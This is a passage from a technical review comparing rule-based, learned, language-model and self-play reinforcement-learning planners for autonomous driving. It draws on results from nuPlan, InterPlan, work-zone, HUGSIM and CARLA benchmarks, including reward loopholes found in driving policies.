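PDM-Closed (for Predictive Driver Model) is a nuPlan planner without learned parts. Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2025), in *Perfect Prediction or Plenty of Proposals?*, describe how it works. At each step it assumes that all other road users will keep their present velocity. It then generates 15 candidate paths, which follow the centre of the lane or run one metre to either side of it, each with five target speeds between 20% and 100% of the speed limit. The acceleration along each path comes from the Intelligent Driver Model, a car-following formula from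 2000:

$$\dot{v} = a\,\big(1 - (v/v_0)^{\delta} - (s^*/s)^2\big)$$

Here $v$ is the car's speed, $v_0$ the target speed, $a$ the maximum acceleration, $s$ the gap to the vehicle ahead and $s^*$ the desired gap, which grows with the car's speed and with how fast it is closing in on that vehicle. The exponent $\delta$ sets how gently the car approaches its target speed. On an empty road, the last term vanishes and the car settles at $v_0$. When the car is close behind a slower vehicle, the last term dominates and the car brakes.

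PDM-Closed next simulates how the car would actually follow each candidate and gives each one a score of the form

$$C_{\text{collision}}\; C_{\text{road}}\; C_{\text{min. progress}} \times \sum_i w_i C_i$$

The sum covers the time left before a possible collision, progress, speed limit, driving direction and comfort. Any of the three factors that multiply this sum can reduce it to zero, so even a very comfortable path scores zero if it ends in a collision. The car follows the best candidate for one step, then the procedure repeats. According to *LLM-Assist* (2024), an emergency brake takes over if even the best candidate would collide within two seconds.

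The best closed-loop entry in the 2023 nuPlan challenge was mostly rule-based, although nuPlan was meant to advance learned planning, as the title of its paper, *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), indicates. *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (2023) reports that an early version of PDM-Hybrid, which adds a learned network to PDM-Closed, placed first among 25 teams. PDM-Closed alone scored 92 to 93 in closed loop, while the Intelligent Driver Model without PDM-Closed's candidates and scoring reached 76 to 77. PDM-Hybrid matched or beat a replay of the human driver's recorded path.

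The result also undermined the case for judging planners by how well they predict a human driver's actions. PDM-Closed scored only 42 on that open-loop measure. In tests by Distelzweig and colleagues, the learned planner GameFormer scored 76 in open loop and 35 in closed loop. *G2DP* (2026) reports that PDM-Open, the learned part of the later published PDM-Hybrid, scores only about 54 in closed loop when it drives alone. Imitation theory gives reason to expect such gaps between open-loop and closed-loop scores.

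These scores come mainly from ordinary traffic. The usual test set, Val14, contains 1,118 scenes, and a car can handle most of them by following its lane. Learned planners have also improved on Val14 since 2023, and CaRL, which was trained by reinforcement learning, now scores 90.6. The challenge showed that a few rules handle routine driving very well, but it did not show what happens when the road ahead is blocked.

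### Work zones from dashcam videos

Roadworks are a good test of PDM-Closed because its developers did not design it for them. In *Dash2Sim*, Ghosh, Pittaluga and colleagues (2026) reconstructed 4,244 work-zone scenes in 17 American cities from ordinary dashcam videos and published them as ROADWork4D. Of these, 2,201 were suitable for closed-loop simulation. The learned planners had been trained on a million nuPlan scenarios, with no further training on work zones. The study tested two versions of PLUTO, one purely learned and one hybrid, in which a rule-based safety mechanism checks the learned proposals.

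| Planner | Type | Score | Score if every mapped lane counts as drivable | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PlanTF | Learned | 17.7 | 22.9 | 4.3% |
| Diffusion Planner | Learned | 24.0 | 30.9 | 51.8% |
| PLUTO | Learned | 32.7 | 43.0 | 10.5% |
| PDM-Closed | Rules | 53.0 | 57.4 | 2.2% |
| PLUTO | Hybrid | 57.5 | 68.8 | 4.7% |

For the main score, the car may use only the lanes that the human driver used, because cones often close the others. The two PLUTO rows give the clearest evidence that rules help, since adding rules to the same learned planner raised the score by almost 25 points.

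None of these planners drives well in a work zone, though. Ghosh and colleagues kept only scenes in which replaying the human driver's path scored above 90 with every mapped lane allowed. The best planner scored 68.8 by the same measure. PDM-Closed has few collisions partly because it makes little progress. In a scene from Charlotte where the driver has to move briefly into the opposite lane to pass a boom lift, PDM-Closed stops behind the cones. Removing all moving road users raised its score by only 3.4 points, so other traffic is not the main difficulty.

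Staying near the centre of a mapped lane works well on ordinary roads, but it seems to cause some of this trouble. Once cones have moved the traffic sideways, the centre of the mapped lane may lie inside the closed area. With the stricter definition of drivable road, the share of scenes in which PDM-Closed left the permitted area rose from 9.4% to 27.3%. For PLUTO, a learned planner whose inputs include lane centrelines as reference lines, it rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Ghosh and colleagues attribute both increases to centreline-following. This explanation is plausible but incomplete, because the Diffusion Planner, which does not get these reference lines, went from 9.2% to 30.9%.

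The strict score also counts only the human's route as safe, so a planner loses points for taking a different route that respects the cones. The selection of scenes may favour rules as well, because the replay had to meet nuPlan's criteria for good driving, which are close to those in PDM-Closed's own scorer. This excluded many scenes in which a careful human braked hard or crossed into a lane that the map forbids.

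Training on work zones improved the learned models. Ghosh and colleagues fine-tuned OneVL, an end-to-end model that predicts the next four seconds of driving from a camera image, on 3,732 of the scenes. Its average sideways error fell from 0.31 to 0.11 metres. Training on Los Angeles alone improved predictions in 15 of the other 16 cities, so the model learned something about work zones that was not tied to particular streets. These are open-loop results, however, and the nuPlan results suggest that a low open-loop error does not necessarily mean good driving. In closed loop, training on work zones from all 17 cities raised PlanTF's score only to about that of the Diffusion Planner without such training, which is less than half of PDM-Closed's score.

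### Textbook planners on a learned model's perception

PDM-Closed plans from the exact positions of everything around it, which a car on the road does not have. Its advantage might disappear if it had to work from the noisy output of a camera system. *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (Look, 2026) tested this with UniAD, a learned model that turns images from six cameras into a driving path. Look froze UniAD's perception and replaced only its planner.

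The sixteen replacements combine four ways of finding a path with four ways of deciding how to drive along it. One path method, hybrid A*, searches positions and headings for a route that a car can physically follow and that avoids stationary obstacles. One driving method optimises steering and acceleration over the next three seconds and compares the car's planned position at every moment with the forecast positions of other vehicles. All sixteen receive UniAD's detected objects, forecasts and road outlines, have no detailed map, and pass their plans to the same controller.

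The test ran in HUGSIM, which renders camera images from three-dimensional reconstructions of real drives and inserts extra cars. Over 436 scenarios, UniAD's own planner scored 32.0 out of 100. Of sixteen textbook planners, nine scored higher and seven lower. The best, hybrid A* with optimisation, scored 41.8. Picking the best of sixteen after seeing the scores slightly exaggerates its advantage. But the 9.7-point gain has a standard error of only 1.4, a second combination gained 9.0, and Look tuned none of the planners on HUGSIM.

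| Inserted car | UniAD's planner | Best textbook planner | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing | 26.6 | 45.4 | +18.8 |
| Oncoming | 12.5 | 30.3 | +17.8 |
| Driving in the same direction | 44.0 | 54.9 | +10.8 |
| Steering at the vehicle | 13.9 | 12.9 | −1.0 |

UniAD's planner hit the standing car in 31 of 80 scenarios, and the textbook planner hit it in 13. The rule "do not drive through occupied space" applies to any detected car, wherever it stands. But when a car suddenly steers at the vehicle, UniAD's forecast doesn't include the turn, so the textbook planner avoids a place where the other car will not be. The textbook planner also drives more slowly at first, so it is sometimes still in the way when UniAD's planner has already passed.

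Keeping the perception fixed also helps to show whether perception or planning caused a crash. UniAD's planner hit a car in 182 runs. In 31 of them the textbook planner completed the route, so the perception must have been good enough for a competent planner, and Look attributes these crashes to planning. In 131 runs both planners hit a car. UniAD may not have detected it, or both plans may have been bad. Running the textbook planner on the simulator's true object positions would distinguish these explanations, but Look leaves that to future work.

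Even in the 31 cases, better detections may explain some of the gain. The two planners share a perception network, but they receive different images because their cars are in different places after the first second, and a slower car has more time to detect an obstacle. General caution doesn't explain the whole gain, though, because the gain was largest, at 14.6 points, in the scenarios where the two cars drove at nearly the same speed over the first four seconds.

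The result covers one learned planner, UniAD, which is not a strong one. It succeeded on only 36% of the familiar routes in Fail2Drive. A newer learned model, WA-JEPA, scores 44.9 on the same HUGSIM scenarios, above every textbook planner. HUGSIM also has no penalty for driving in the oncoming lane, which helps a planner that tends to swerve around obstacles.

### PDM-Closed on InterPlan

The strongest evidence against hand-written rules comes from InterPlan, a benchmark introduced in *Can Vehicle Motion Planning Generalize to Realistic Long-tail Scenarios?* (2024). It modifies nuPlan scenes by adding accidents, construction zones, badly parked vehicles and pedestrians who step into the road, or by changing the destination so that the car has to change lanes in traffic. Distelzweig and colleagues found that PDM-Closed scored 92.3 on the routine scenes of Val14 and 41.9 on 80 InterPlan scenes.

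That is a relative loss of about 55%. In the results that Fan, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *SAH-Drive*, collected, PlanTF falls from 77 to 33, a loss of 57%, and the Diffusion Planner from 83 to 24, a loss of 71%. PLUTO, which they list as a learned planner, falls from 78 to 48, a loss of only 38%, and ends up above PDM-Closed. Rules as such therefore have no clear advantage on these scenes. The scores by type of scene show where PDM-Closed fails:

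| Type of scene | PDM-Closed | PLUTO | Hybrid language-model planner | SAH-Drive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Construction zone | 18 | 54 | 27 | 72 |
| Accident | 0 | 9 | 20 | 44 |
| Jaywalking pedestrian | 48 | 56 | 48 | 47 |
| Edging past a parked vehicle | 74 | 82 | 93 | 80 |
| Overtaking an obstacle | 9 | 17 | 28 | 78 |
| Lane change, light traffic | 62 | 47 | 81 | 64 |
| Lane change, medium traffic | 62 | 47 | 48 | 63 |
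| Lane change, dense traffic | 62 | 68 | 80 | 63 |
| Average | 42 | 48 | 53 | 64 |

Suppose a van two metres wide has stopped in the middle of the lane. A car of the same width has to move more than two metres sideways to pass it, but PDM-Closed's candidates deviate from the centre by at most one metre. Each candidate either hits the van or stops behind it, and a candidate that makes no progress also scores zero. The scorer works as intended here, but none of the candidates is a good path.

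Adding suitable candidates recovers much of the lost performance. *AGENTS-LLM* (2025) reports an InterPlan score of 51.9 for a version of PDM-Closed whose candidates may deviate by up to four metres. SPDM, proposed by Distelzweig and colleagues, adds paths into the other lanes along the route. It uses 60 candidates instead of 15 and scores 63.7. PDM-Closed stays at 43.0 even with 60 candidates of its original kind, so the gain comes from the variety of candidates rather than their number.

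The setting that works best for SPDM on rare scenes slightly lowers its score on routine ones. On Val14 the score falls from 92.3 with 15 candidates to 91.6 with 60. A likely reason is that a larger set contains more paths that look good only because the planner assumes constant velocities. Engineers would probably accept losing 0.7 points on routine scenes to gain more than 20 on rare ones, but the right balance depends on how common blocked roads are, which neither test set measures. SPDM also still cannot handle some scenes. *Driving is a Game* (2025) notes that it excludes lanes in the opposite direction, although a driver sometimes has to use one to get past an obstacle.

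In *RAD-LAD*, Ghosh, Narasimhan and colleagues (2026) removed this restriction too. They found that PDM-Closed computes its paths once, at the start of a run, and never updates them. Their planner, RAD, searches for new paths at every step, includes neighbouring and oncoming lanes, rewards getting closer to the destination, and relaxes the rules about lanes and driving direction when the road is blocked. It scores 72 on InterPlan and still 92.3 on Val14. RAD also uses typical manoeuvres taken from recorded human driving, so it combines domain knowledge with data. Its designers tuned it on scenes outside the benchmark set, but they knew what kinds of scene PDM-Closed had failed in. The InterPlan score, like the score of Fail2Drive's rule-based driver, therefore measures rules that people had already repaired.

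In one experiment, learned planners did not benefit from the same scorer in the same way. Distelzweig and colleagues had several learned models generate 15 candidates each and used PDM-Closed's scorer to choose among them. On InterPlan, the purely learned candidates scored between 1 and 35, all below PDM-Closed's 42. Better forecasts of other road users did not help either. When a planner called DTPP was given their true future movements, its InterPlan score fell from 37 to 25.

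Small differences in InterPlan scores mean little. The benchmark has only eighty scenes, about ten for each of eight types, and published scores for the same planner vary widely. Fan and colleagues report 24 for the Diffusion Planner, while *G2DP* reports 52.9. The scores also differ within individual scene types, such as 7 and 26 for jaywalking pedestrians. It is therefore safer to compare scores within one paper than between papers.

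### Rules that resemble the exam

PDM-Closed's scorer closely follows nuPlan's own metric, which may explain part of the planner's success. PDM-Closed also benefits from simulating the controller that nuPlan uses to turn a plan into motion, and from the orderly driving of the surrounding cars, which follow the Intelligent Driver Model in nuPlan's reactive mode.

A planner's score on nuPlan depends partly on the controller that carries out its plans. When Ghosh and colleagues replaced nuPlan's standard controller with a more accurate one, the score of their learned planner rose from 78.4 to 82.5 without any change to its plans. Earlier work found that even the human driver's recorded path loses about three points under the standard controller. Some of the gap between rule-based and learned planners on nuPlan therefore reflects how well their plans suit that controller.

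Look's textbook planners choose paths using their own cost functions, so comparing them with PDM-Closed gives a rough estimate of how much copying the metric helps. The best of them on Val14 scored 90.4 with reactive traffic, against 92.1 for PDM-Closed. On the harder Test14-hard, it scored 79.3 against 75.2, but researchers had built that set from scenes that PDM-Closed handles badly. The planners also differ in other ways. Still, if copying the metric fully explained PDM-Closed's results, a planner that doesn't copy it should have scored much lower on routine scenes.

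PDM-Closed's scorer helps other planners least in rare scenes. The Diffusion Planner scores about 83 on Val14 by itself and 91 when the scorer picks from its candidates. On InterPlan, which tests rare scenes, it scores about 26 with the scorer, while others report 24 or 25 without it. The scorer can only choose from the candidates it is given, and in an unfamiliar scene there may be no good one among them.

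A metric can also penalise correct driving in a rare scene. In a work zone, the only legal path may cross a line or enter an oncoming lane, and nuPlan's standard rules deduct points for both. A planner that maximises its score under these rules will wait behind the cones. On a real road, nobody gives the planner a metric, so the HUGSIM result is more persuasive than the nuPlan results, even though its advantage was over a weaker planner.

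### Language models on top of rules

A pretrained language model might supply a manoeuvre or an exception that the designers of a rule-based planner forgot. Text from the internet describes many situations that driving logs hardly contain, such as a police officer waving cars through a red light. The paper that introduced InterPlan also proposed a hybrid planner in which a language model chooses the behaviour. Fan and colleagues list its score as 53, eleven points above PDM-Closed.

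The language-model hybrid's advantage over PDM-Closed may not come from the language model. PDM-Closed cannot change lanes, so any addition that gives it new manoeuvres will raise its score on scenes that require them. Allowing wider sideways movements brought it to 51.9, almost the same as the hybrid, and SPDM and RAD scored higher without a language model. SAH-Drive, which pairs PDM-Closed with a path-generating model trained without text, reached 64. The hybrid's results across scene types are also odd if the language model supplies general knowledge. The hybrid was excellent at edging past parked vehicles, no better than PDM-Closed with jaywalking pedestrians, and worse at changing lanes in medium traffic.

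RAD-LAD allows a cleaner comparison because the same researchers built and tested the rules (RAD), the language model (LAD) and the combination. LAD is a small model, with 0.6 billion parameters, that receives the positions of lanes and road users and picks a path from a fixed set. On InterPlan, LAD alone scored 40, RAD alone 72, and the two together 74. Improving the rules raised the score by 30 points, while adding the language model raised it by 2, which could easily be chance on 80 scenes. The 2-point gain also can't be attributed to language specifically, because Ghosh and colleagues did not report how much RAD gains from a learned partner without a language model.

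They did separate the ingredients within LAD, on Test14-hard. The starting point was PlanTF:

| Step | Score |
|---|---|
| PlanTF | 61.6 |
| Track 128 road users instead of 32 | 59.7 |
| Add stationary objects such as cones and barriers | 68.5 |
| New output layer for choosing a path | 68.9 |
| Add the language model and questions about traffic scenes | 69.8 |
| Add short descriptions of the car's own manoeuvre | 70.8 |

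Giving the planner the cones' positions raised its score by almost nine points, while everything that involves language added less than two. LAD's nine-point lead over PlanTF is therefore a misleading measure of how much language helps.

Another group of designs uses a second component only when the rule-based planner finds no good plan. *LLM-Assist* consults a language model when PDM-Closed's best candidate scores below a threshold. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) switches to a policy trained by reinforcement learning when every candidate scores zero. This keeps the slow or less reliable component out of ordinary driving. But the scorer that triggers the fallback assumes constant velocities, so it will trigger it for a parked van but may not for a pedestrian who is about to turn into the road. Unlike the safety filters with proofs, these scorers guarantee nothing about the next few seconds.

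### Driving models that reason in words

A vision-language-action model goes further and serves as the entire driver. It is built from a pretrained model, takes images and text as input, and outputs a path. Many of these models write a few sentences about the scene before they act. If that text adds useful knowledge, turning it off should make the driving worse, especially in unusual scenes.

Ling and colleagues ran SimLingo with and without its written reasoning on Bench2Drive, a set of 220 CARLA routes, and repeated each route several times. The reasoning clearly improved driving on 14.5% of the routes, clearly worsened it on 23.6%, and made no detectable difference on the rest. The car successfully completed 66.9% of routes with written reasoning at every moment and 69.6% without any.

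The method, BLUE, adds a tiny network that uses the model's internal state to determine at each moment whether to generate text. The model generated text about a fifth of the time, and the success rate rose to 76.2%. Generating text at random half of the time gave 71.0%, so some of that improvement did not come from good timing. The remaining gain of about five points is evidence that text can help when it comes at the right moment.

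A switch that turned the reasoning text on for complex routes reached a success rate of only 71.4%, although reasoning would be expected to help in complicated traffic. The moments when the text helped also differed between models. When Ling and colleagues applied the switch they had trained for another driving model, CriticVLA, to SimLingo, SimLingo's success rate dropped from 76.2% to 71.6%. The text therefore seems to correct, or disturb, the habits of one particular network rather than supply facts about the world that the driver lacked, since such facts should help both models in the same situations.

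On the unfamiliar routes of Fail2Drive, BLUE had a success rate of 59.0%, compared with 55.0% for SimLingo. Relative to familiar routes, BLUE's success rate fell by 29.8% and SimLingo's by 30.6%. Choosing better moments for text somewhat improved driving on both kinds of route but hardly changed the relative drop between them.

The work-zone data support the same conclusion. Without fine-tuning, the version of OneVL that writes out its reasoning had an average position error of 1.55 metres, compared with 1.39 for the version that answers directly. The reasoning version repeatedly reported that nothing in the scene needed attention while the car was passing cones and barriers. Ghosh and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on work-zone data, which reduced the errors to 0.82 and 0.81 metres. Fine-tuning improved all versions far more than any choice of reasoning style did.

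Models that write no text are also competitive. On Bench2Drive, BevAD completed 72.7% of routes without any training on language, close to the 73.3% of CriticVLA and the 73.7% of TakeVLA, two vision-language-action models from 2026. The comparison is uneven because BevAD uses six cameras and the other two use one. BevAD's extra cameras may make up for knowledge it lacks, or the other models' knowledge may make up for having fewer cameras.

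A model that stops generating sentences still has, in its weights, what it learned from text and images before it learned to drive. That knowledge may help it recognise a deer or a fallen tree. To measure this effect, researchers would have to train the same driving network twice, once from pretrained weights and once from random ones, and compare the two on rare scenes. The closest evidence in these experiments comes from the step that added a language model to LAD. It raised the score by 0.85 points, but it also brought a larger network and new training questions.

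## Experiments that train on scenarios written from knowledge

PDM-Closed stops behind a van in the middle of the lane because its designers gave it no path around one. Designers can instead describe the situation and let the controller learn how to respond. An expert might specify that roadworks consist of cones closing a lane, sometimes with workers beside them. A simulator then generates thousands of variants for the controller to practise on. The expert's knowledge enters through the training data and the reward, so the controller doesn't need hand-written rules to choose the car's actions on the road.

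### ChauffeurNet

In *ChauffeurNet*, Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018) tried an early form of this at Waymo. Their network predicted the car's path from an overhead picture of the road, the route, the traffic lights and the other road users. They first trained it only to imitate about 60 days of expert driving. In simulation, it hit cars parked beside a narrow street or got stuck behind them. The recordings contained no collisions, so the network could learn to avoid them only indirectly.

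The network also received the car's own recent motion as input, which risked causal confusion. It could learn to stop at a stop sign only when the car was already slowing down, so it would never start braking by itself. Bansal and colleagues therefore hid the past motion in half of the training examples.

Bansal and colleagues added examples of recovery by altering recorded paths. They kept the start and end of a path, moved its midpoint by up to half a metre along each axis, turned the car there by up to 60 degrees, and fitted a smooth curve through the new point. The second half of the curve shows how to get back on course. They gave altered examples a tenth of the weight of real ones, so that the network would not learn to swerve. They deliberately kept the altered paths that hit other vehicles or left the road.

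They then added penalties that told the network what was wrong with such paths. The collision penalty is

$$L_{\text{collision}} = \frac{1}{WH}\sum_{x,y} B(x,y)\,O(x,y)$$

where $B(x,y)$ is the predicted probability that the car covers a given pixel, $O(x,y)$ is one if another road user is there and zero otherwise, and $W$ and $H$ are the width and height of the picture. A similar penalty applies to pixels outside the road. On unaltered recordings, the collision penalty soon stops teaching anything, because a network that follows the expert closely never overlaps another vehicle. The altered paths keep it active.

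Bansal and colleagues tested the ingredients in simulation, with 20 variants of each situation:

| Training | Recovers when it starts off course | Hits a parked car |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | Never | About half the time |
| Altered paths added | Half the time | About half the time |
| Penalties added as well | Half the time | About half the time |
| Same, with imitation given half the weight | Always | About half the time |
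| Same, with imitation switched off for a random half of the examples | Always | 10% |

Adding the penalties made little difference in these two tests until the designers also reduced the influence of imitation in training. But the last version was sometimes too aggressive in passing a slow car and grazed the edge of the road. In open loop, the imitation-only network had the smaller prediction error, although it drove far worse.

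The final network also drove a real car at Waymo's private testing facility (Waymo, 2018). Bansal and colleagues report that it could still be too aggressive in novel and rare situations. This is unsurprising, because altering the car's path puts it in a new position but doesn't add a new kind of event. Bansal and colleagues expected exploring rare scenarios in simulation, perhaps with reinforcement learning, to bring further progress.

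### Streets generated by TerraZero

In *TerraZero*, Wu, Rangesh and colleagues (2026) at the company Applied Intuition trained a driving network using real road maps but no recorded driving. The network starts from random weights and learns through self-play, in which copies of it drive many of the vehicles in a scene and every copy contributes experience.

A program fills each map with other things to deal with:

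- construction zones, with cones in a grid, in a taper or across a lane, and sometimes with workers
- crashed vehicles, arranged as a scattered group, a rear-end chain, a side-on collision or a fan
- parked cars, buses and lorries, and loose obstacles in the road
- pedestrians who use crossings, and jaywalkers who step out elsewhere
- scripted vehicles, some of which follow the Intelligent Driver Model while others plan much as PDM-Closed does.

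The program varies the mix, numbers, sizes and positions between episodes, so a single map can produce practically unlimited scenes, though every scene is a variant of something a person thought to include.

The reward includes penalties for breaking traffic rules. Reaching a goal adds one point, violating a stop sign subtracts five, and crossing a red light subtracts $3 + 0.1v$, where $v$ is the speed in metres per second. At 20 metres per second, running a red light therefore cancels the reward for five goals. Other penalties cover collisions, leaving the road, harsh manoeuvres and straying from the lane. Many of their weights vary randomly between vehicles, so the traffic includes both careful and reckless drivers. The network receives its vehicle's penalty weights as an input, so designers can later request careful driving without retraining it.

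### Loopholes in the reward

A penalty covers only what its formula measures. *CaRL* (Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues, 2025) describes an older reward function that gave a simulated car points at every moment it drove at the correct speed. At a red light the correct speed is zero, so a stationary car kept receiving points. Some policies learned to stay put when the light turned green and wait for the next red.

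CaRL's own reward removes this incentive:

$$r_t = RC_t \prod_i p_{t,i} - T$$

Here $RC_t$ is the share of the route completed in step $t$. Each factor $p_{t,i}$ falls below one while the car breaks a soft rule, such as the speed limit. A serious infraction ends the episode, and $T$ is one for a collision or a red-light violation and zero otherwise. A route can be completed only once, so the car gets no reward for waiting.

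Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, found a different loophole. They trained cars on a map of Tartu in Estonia and penalised them for crossing a stop line on red. The line spanned only the lane entering the junction, and some cars drove around it through the oncoming lane. This explained about 16% of the 110 red-light violations they inspected in CARLA. Most of the others arose because CARLA defines a violation differently. Stop signs carried no penalty, and the cars generally stopped at them only when another vehicle was approaching.

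A hand-written rule can have loopholes too, but reinforcement learning searches for them. So designers have to watch what a trained policy does as well as read its reward function.

### Randomized dynamics

In domain randomization, designers vary the simulator's physical properties during training so that the policy does not depend on one set of values. This method addresses the problem of the two cars whose steering fitted the same recordings, because the policy must handle both cars.

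Sisask and colleagues varied the strength of steering and acceleration by up to 10% without giving the policy this information as input. Without this variation, their cars made no meaningful progress in CARLA because they steered too much or too little. This is good evidence that even modest randomization can matter when a policy moves to a different simulator.

However, it helps only within the chosen range. Sisask and colleagues drew friction coefficients between 0.7 and 1.3, so their cars trained on many kinds of dry road but never on anything as slippery as ice. TerraZero varies four properties, including steering response and the acceleration limit, between 0.5 and 1.5 times their normal values. But its policy receives these values as inputs. A real car would have to estimate them, which is the same difficulty a safety filter has with friction.

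### Scores on routine and rare scenes

TerraZero scored 94.19 on the routine scenes of nuPlan's Val14 and 70.87 on the 80 scenes of InterPlan. SPDM, the rule-based planner with extra candidate paths, scored at best 92.28 and 63.66, but it needed different settings for each benchmark. With the 15 candidates that work best on routine scenes, SPDM scored only 42.00 on InterPlan. TerraZero used one trained network for both benchmarks, although Wu and colleagues set its reward and dynamics inputs separately for each.

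Wu and colleagues say TerraZero beats every earlier planner on InterPlan, but they don't compare it with RAD, the rule-based planner that scored 72 on that benchmark and 92.3 on Val14. The order of the top planners is also uncertain. If scores vary by about 40 points from scene to scene, which is plausible when failures score zero, an average over 80 scenes has a standard error of about 4.5 points. TerraZero's score of 71.31 on a larger InterPlan set of 335 scenes is more reliable. Flow Planner and G2DP, which learned from recorded driving, score about 62 on that set.

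The results indicate that training on generated scenes brought a learned policy to about the level of the best hand-written planners, without using a rule-based planner at run time. This is a large improvement over the earlier learned planners that fell far behind on InterPlan.

Low route progress limits TerraZero's score. On the larger set, this component is 67.1, while the components for drivable area, avoiding at-fault collisions and time to collision are all above 93. The car usually drives safely but often doesn't get as far as it should. Driving direction is the second-lowest component, at 88.8. Some of that loss may be unavoidable, since passing an obstacle can require driving in the oncoming lane.

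### Foreseen and unforeseen cases

Most of InterPlan's scene types, such as construction zones, accidents and jaywalkers, have close counterparts among the hazards that TerraZero's program generates. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the InterPlan scenes "resemble scenes the policy already practices". The other cars in InterPlan follow the Intelligent Driver Model, as do some of the cars in TerraZero's training.

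An InterPlan accident is therefore rare in recorded traffic but not new to TerraZero. The result shows that designers can make a rare case familiar to the policy if they foresee it, but not how the policy copes with a case that nobody foresaw. CaRL's result in CARLA has the same limitation, because Jaeger and colleagues trained CaRL on the seven types of hazard that appear in the test. Even with that training, CaRL scored 64, behind the 73 of PDM-Lite, a rule-based driver that is told which hazard is coming.

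Training on foreseen cases is still valuable because people can name many dangerous situations that logs hardly contain, and a generator can produce them far faster than a fleet can record them. Fine-tuning on work zones recovered from dashcam footage also prepares a controller for a rare case, but someone has to film it first. Training doesn't make these cases easy, since TerraZero still scores 25% lower on InterPlan than on routine scenes.

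Researchers could measure how a policy responds to unforeseen cases by switching off one scenario generator at a time during training. For example, testing a policy on jaywalkers after training it on all the other scenarios would show whether practice with cones and crashed cars helps when a pedestrian steps into the road. Wu and colleagues do not report such a test, nor do they report results for a policy trained without any of the rare scenes.

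### Scenario content or scale

Without that comparison, we can't tell how much of TerraZero's performance comes from the designed scenes and how much from the amount of practice, the reward or the randomized dynamics. Wu and colleagues credit the scenes. The most direct support for their view comes from a much smaller experiment in *Scenario-Based Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Automated Driving Decision Making* (2025). A policy trained there for a million steps on 300 recorded motorway scenes, without the challenging synthetic ones, did not generalize robustly to other driving behaviour. But 300 scenes are very few, so more recordings might also have helped.

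Scale also matters. Jaeger and colleagues increased CaRL's training from 10 million to 300 million samples with the same types of hazard, and its driving score in CARLA rose from 31 to 64. They also enlarged the training batches, so the extra samples may not explain the whole gain.

A self-play policy in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* offers a rough comparison with TerraZero. It trained on nuPlan maps with a simple reward for reaching goals, avoiding collisions and staying on the road, and without TerraZero's generated hazards. Its InterPlan results come from the 80-scene set, as do those of PDM-Closed, while TerraZero's components come from the 335-scene set:

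| InterPlan component | PDM-Closed | Simple self-play | TerraZero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route progress | 44.9 | 69.6 | 67.1 |
| No at-fault collision | 91.3 | 90.0 | 95.5 |
| Time to collision | 90.0 | 65.0 | 93.4 |
| Driving direction | 100 | 61.3 | 88.8 |
| Overall score | 41.7 | 42.1 | 71.3 |

The simple policy got as far along the route as TerraZero without practising on designed roadworks or accidents. It lost points because it drove too close to others, went the wrong way and drove roughly, with a comfort score of only 11. TerraZero's reward penalises wrong-way and rough driving, so the traffic rules in the reward may explain much of its lead. The lead is also almost as large on routine scenes (27 points) as on rare ones (29 points). This comparison can't settle what caused the lead, because the two systems differ in many other ways and a reckless policy may make progress that a careful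 one would rightly give up.

The strongest evidence that scale can produce some rare-case skills comes from Gigaflow, a self-play system built at Apple. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) describes training it for 1.6 billion simulated kilometres on variants of eight maps, with no scripted scenarios or human driving data. In one test, an obstruction closed all but one lane of a motorway. The cars crashed after 100 million training steps, sometimes merged after 10 billion, and all got through after 100 billion. In a harder test, road closures forced three streams of traffic to merge into one without traffic lights, and the cars did this reliably only after a trillion steps.

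The training run cost under $8,000, at the reported price of less than $5 per million kilometres, so waiting for such skills to emerge is affordable in a simulator without camera images. Gigaflow also scored 93.8 on Val14, so training for routine driving evidently does not require designed rare scenes. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues do not report an InterPlan score, which would have been the most useful comparison with TerraZero.

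Gigaflow's cars had encountered stationary vehicles and traffic jams in training, so the closures combined familiar parts in a new way. The experiment gives no evidence that more driving would teach a car about ice if the simulator had none. Other attempts at self-play have been less successful. Sisask and colleagues followed Gigaflow's approach with networks about a tenth of the size and scored about 30 on a set of CARLA routes where Gigaflow scored 93.

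More training steps do not help much if the other drivers are too uniform. In *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, policies trained for 100 billion steps rarely hit copies of themselves, but their collision rate was about ten times higher among cars that followed the Intelligent Driver Model. That gap did not close steadily with training. Gigaflow varied its drivers' rewards, which probably helped it avoid this problem.

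Variety in roads and starting positions also matters. When *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) increased the number of training scenarios from 10 to 50,000 and kept the reward fixed, the at-fault collision rate fell from 14% to between 0.5% and 1%. A version of TerraZero trained on only five synthetic towns transferred almost as well as versions trained on hundreds of thousands of recorded scenes. But TerraZero places vehicles at random, so even five towns provide an enormous number of starting positions.

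### A condition absent from training

One of Wu and colleagues' tests does involve a condition missing from the policy's training. They trained a version only on American cities, where traffic keeps to the right, and ran it in Singapore, where traffic keeps to the left. It scored 0.747 for similarity to recorded human driving, almost the same as the 0.748 scored by a version whose training included Singapore.

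This success is less surprising given that the policy receives the direction of each lane relative to the car, which makes following a lane much the same task on either side of the road. The designers used domain knowledge when they chose inputs that made the new condition familiar.

The same may hold for some unfamiliar objects. If the simulator represents every obstacle as a box, the policy gets the same input for a fallen tree as for a skip of the same size. But PlanT also worked from object positions, and it failed at construction sites when the cones were missing. TerraZero's varied layouts should make such shortcuts harder to learn, but nobody has run that test on it.

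A real car would also have to produce the boxes that TerraZero receives from the simulator, and a camera system that has never seen a fallen tree may not detect one. Researchers have started to link self-play policies to pretrained vision networks, as in TerraTransfer, a system described in *SHRED* (2026).

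## Experiments with adversarial examples and adversarial training

The roadworks and jaywalkers in TerraZero's training came from a list that people wrote. An adversary replaces part of that list with a program that searches for inputs, forces or traffic that make a particular controller fail. Designers can then train the controller on what the program finds. People still have to decide what the program may change, and much of the evidence depends on that decision.

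### Three kinds of adversary

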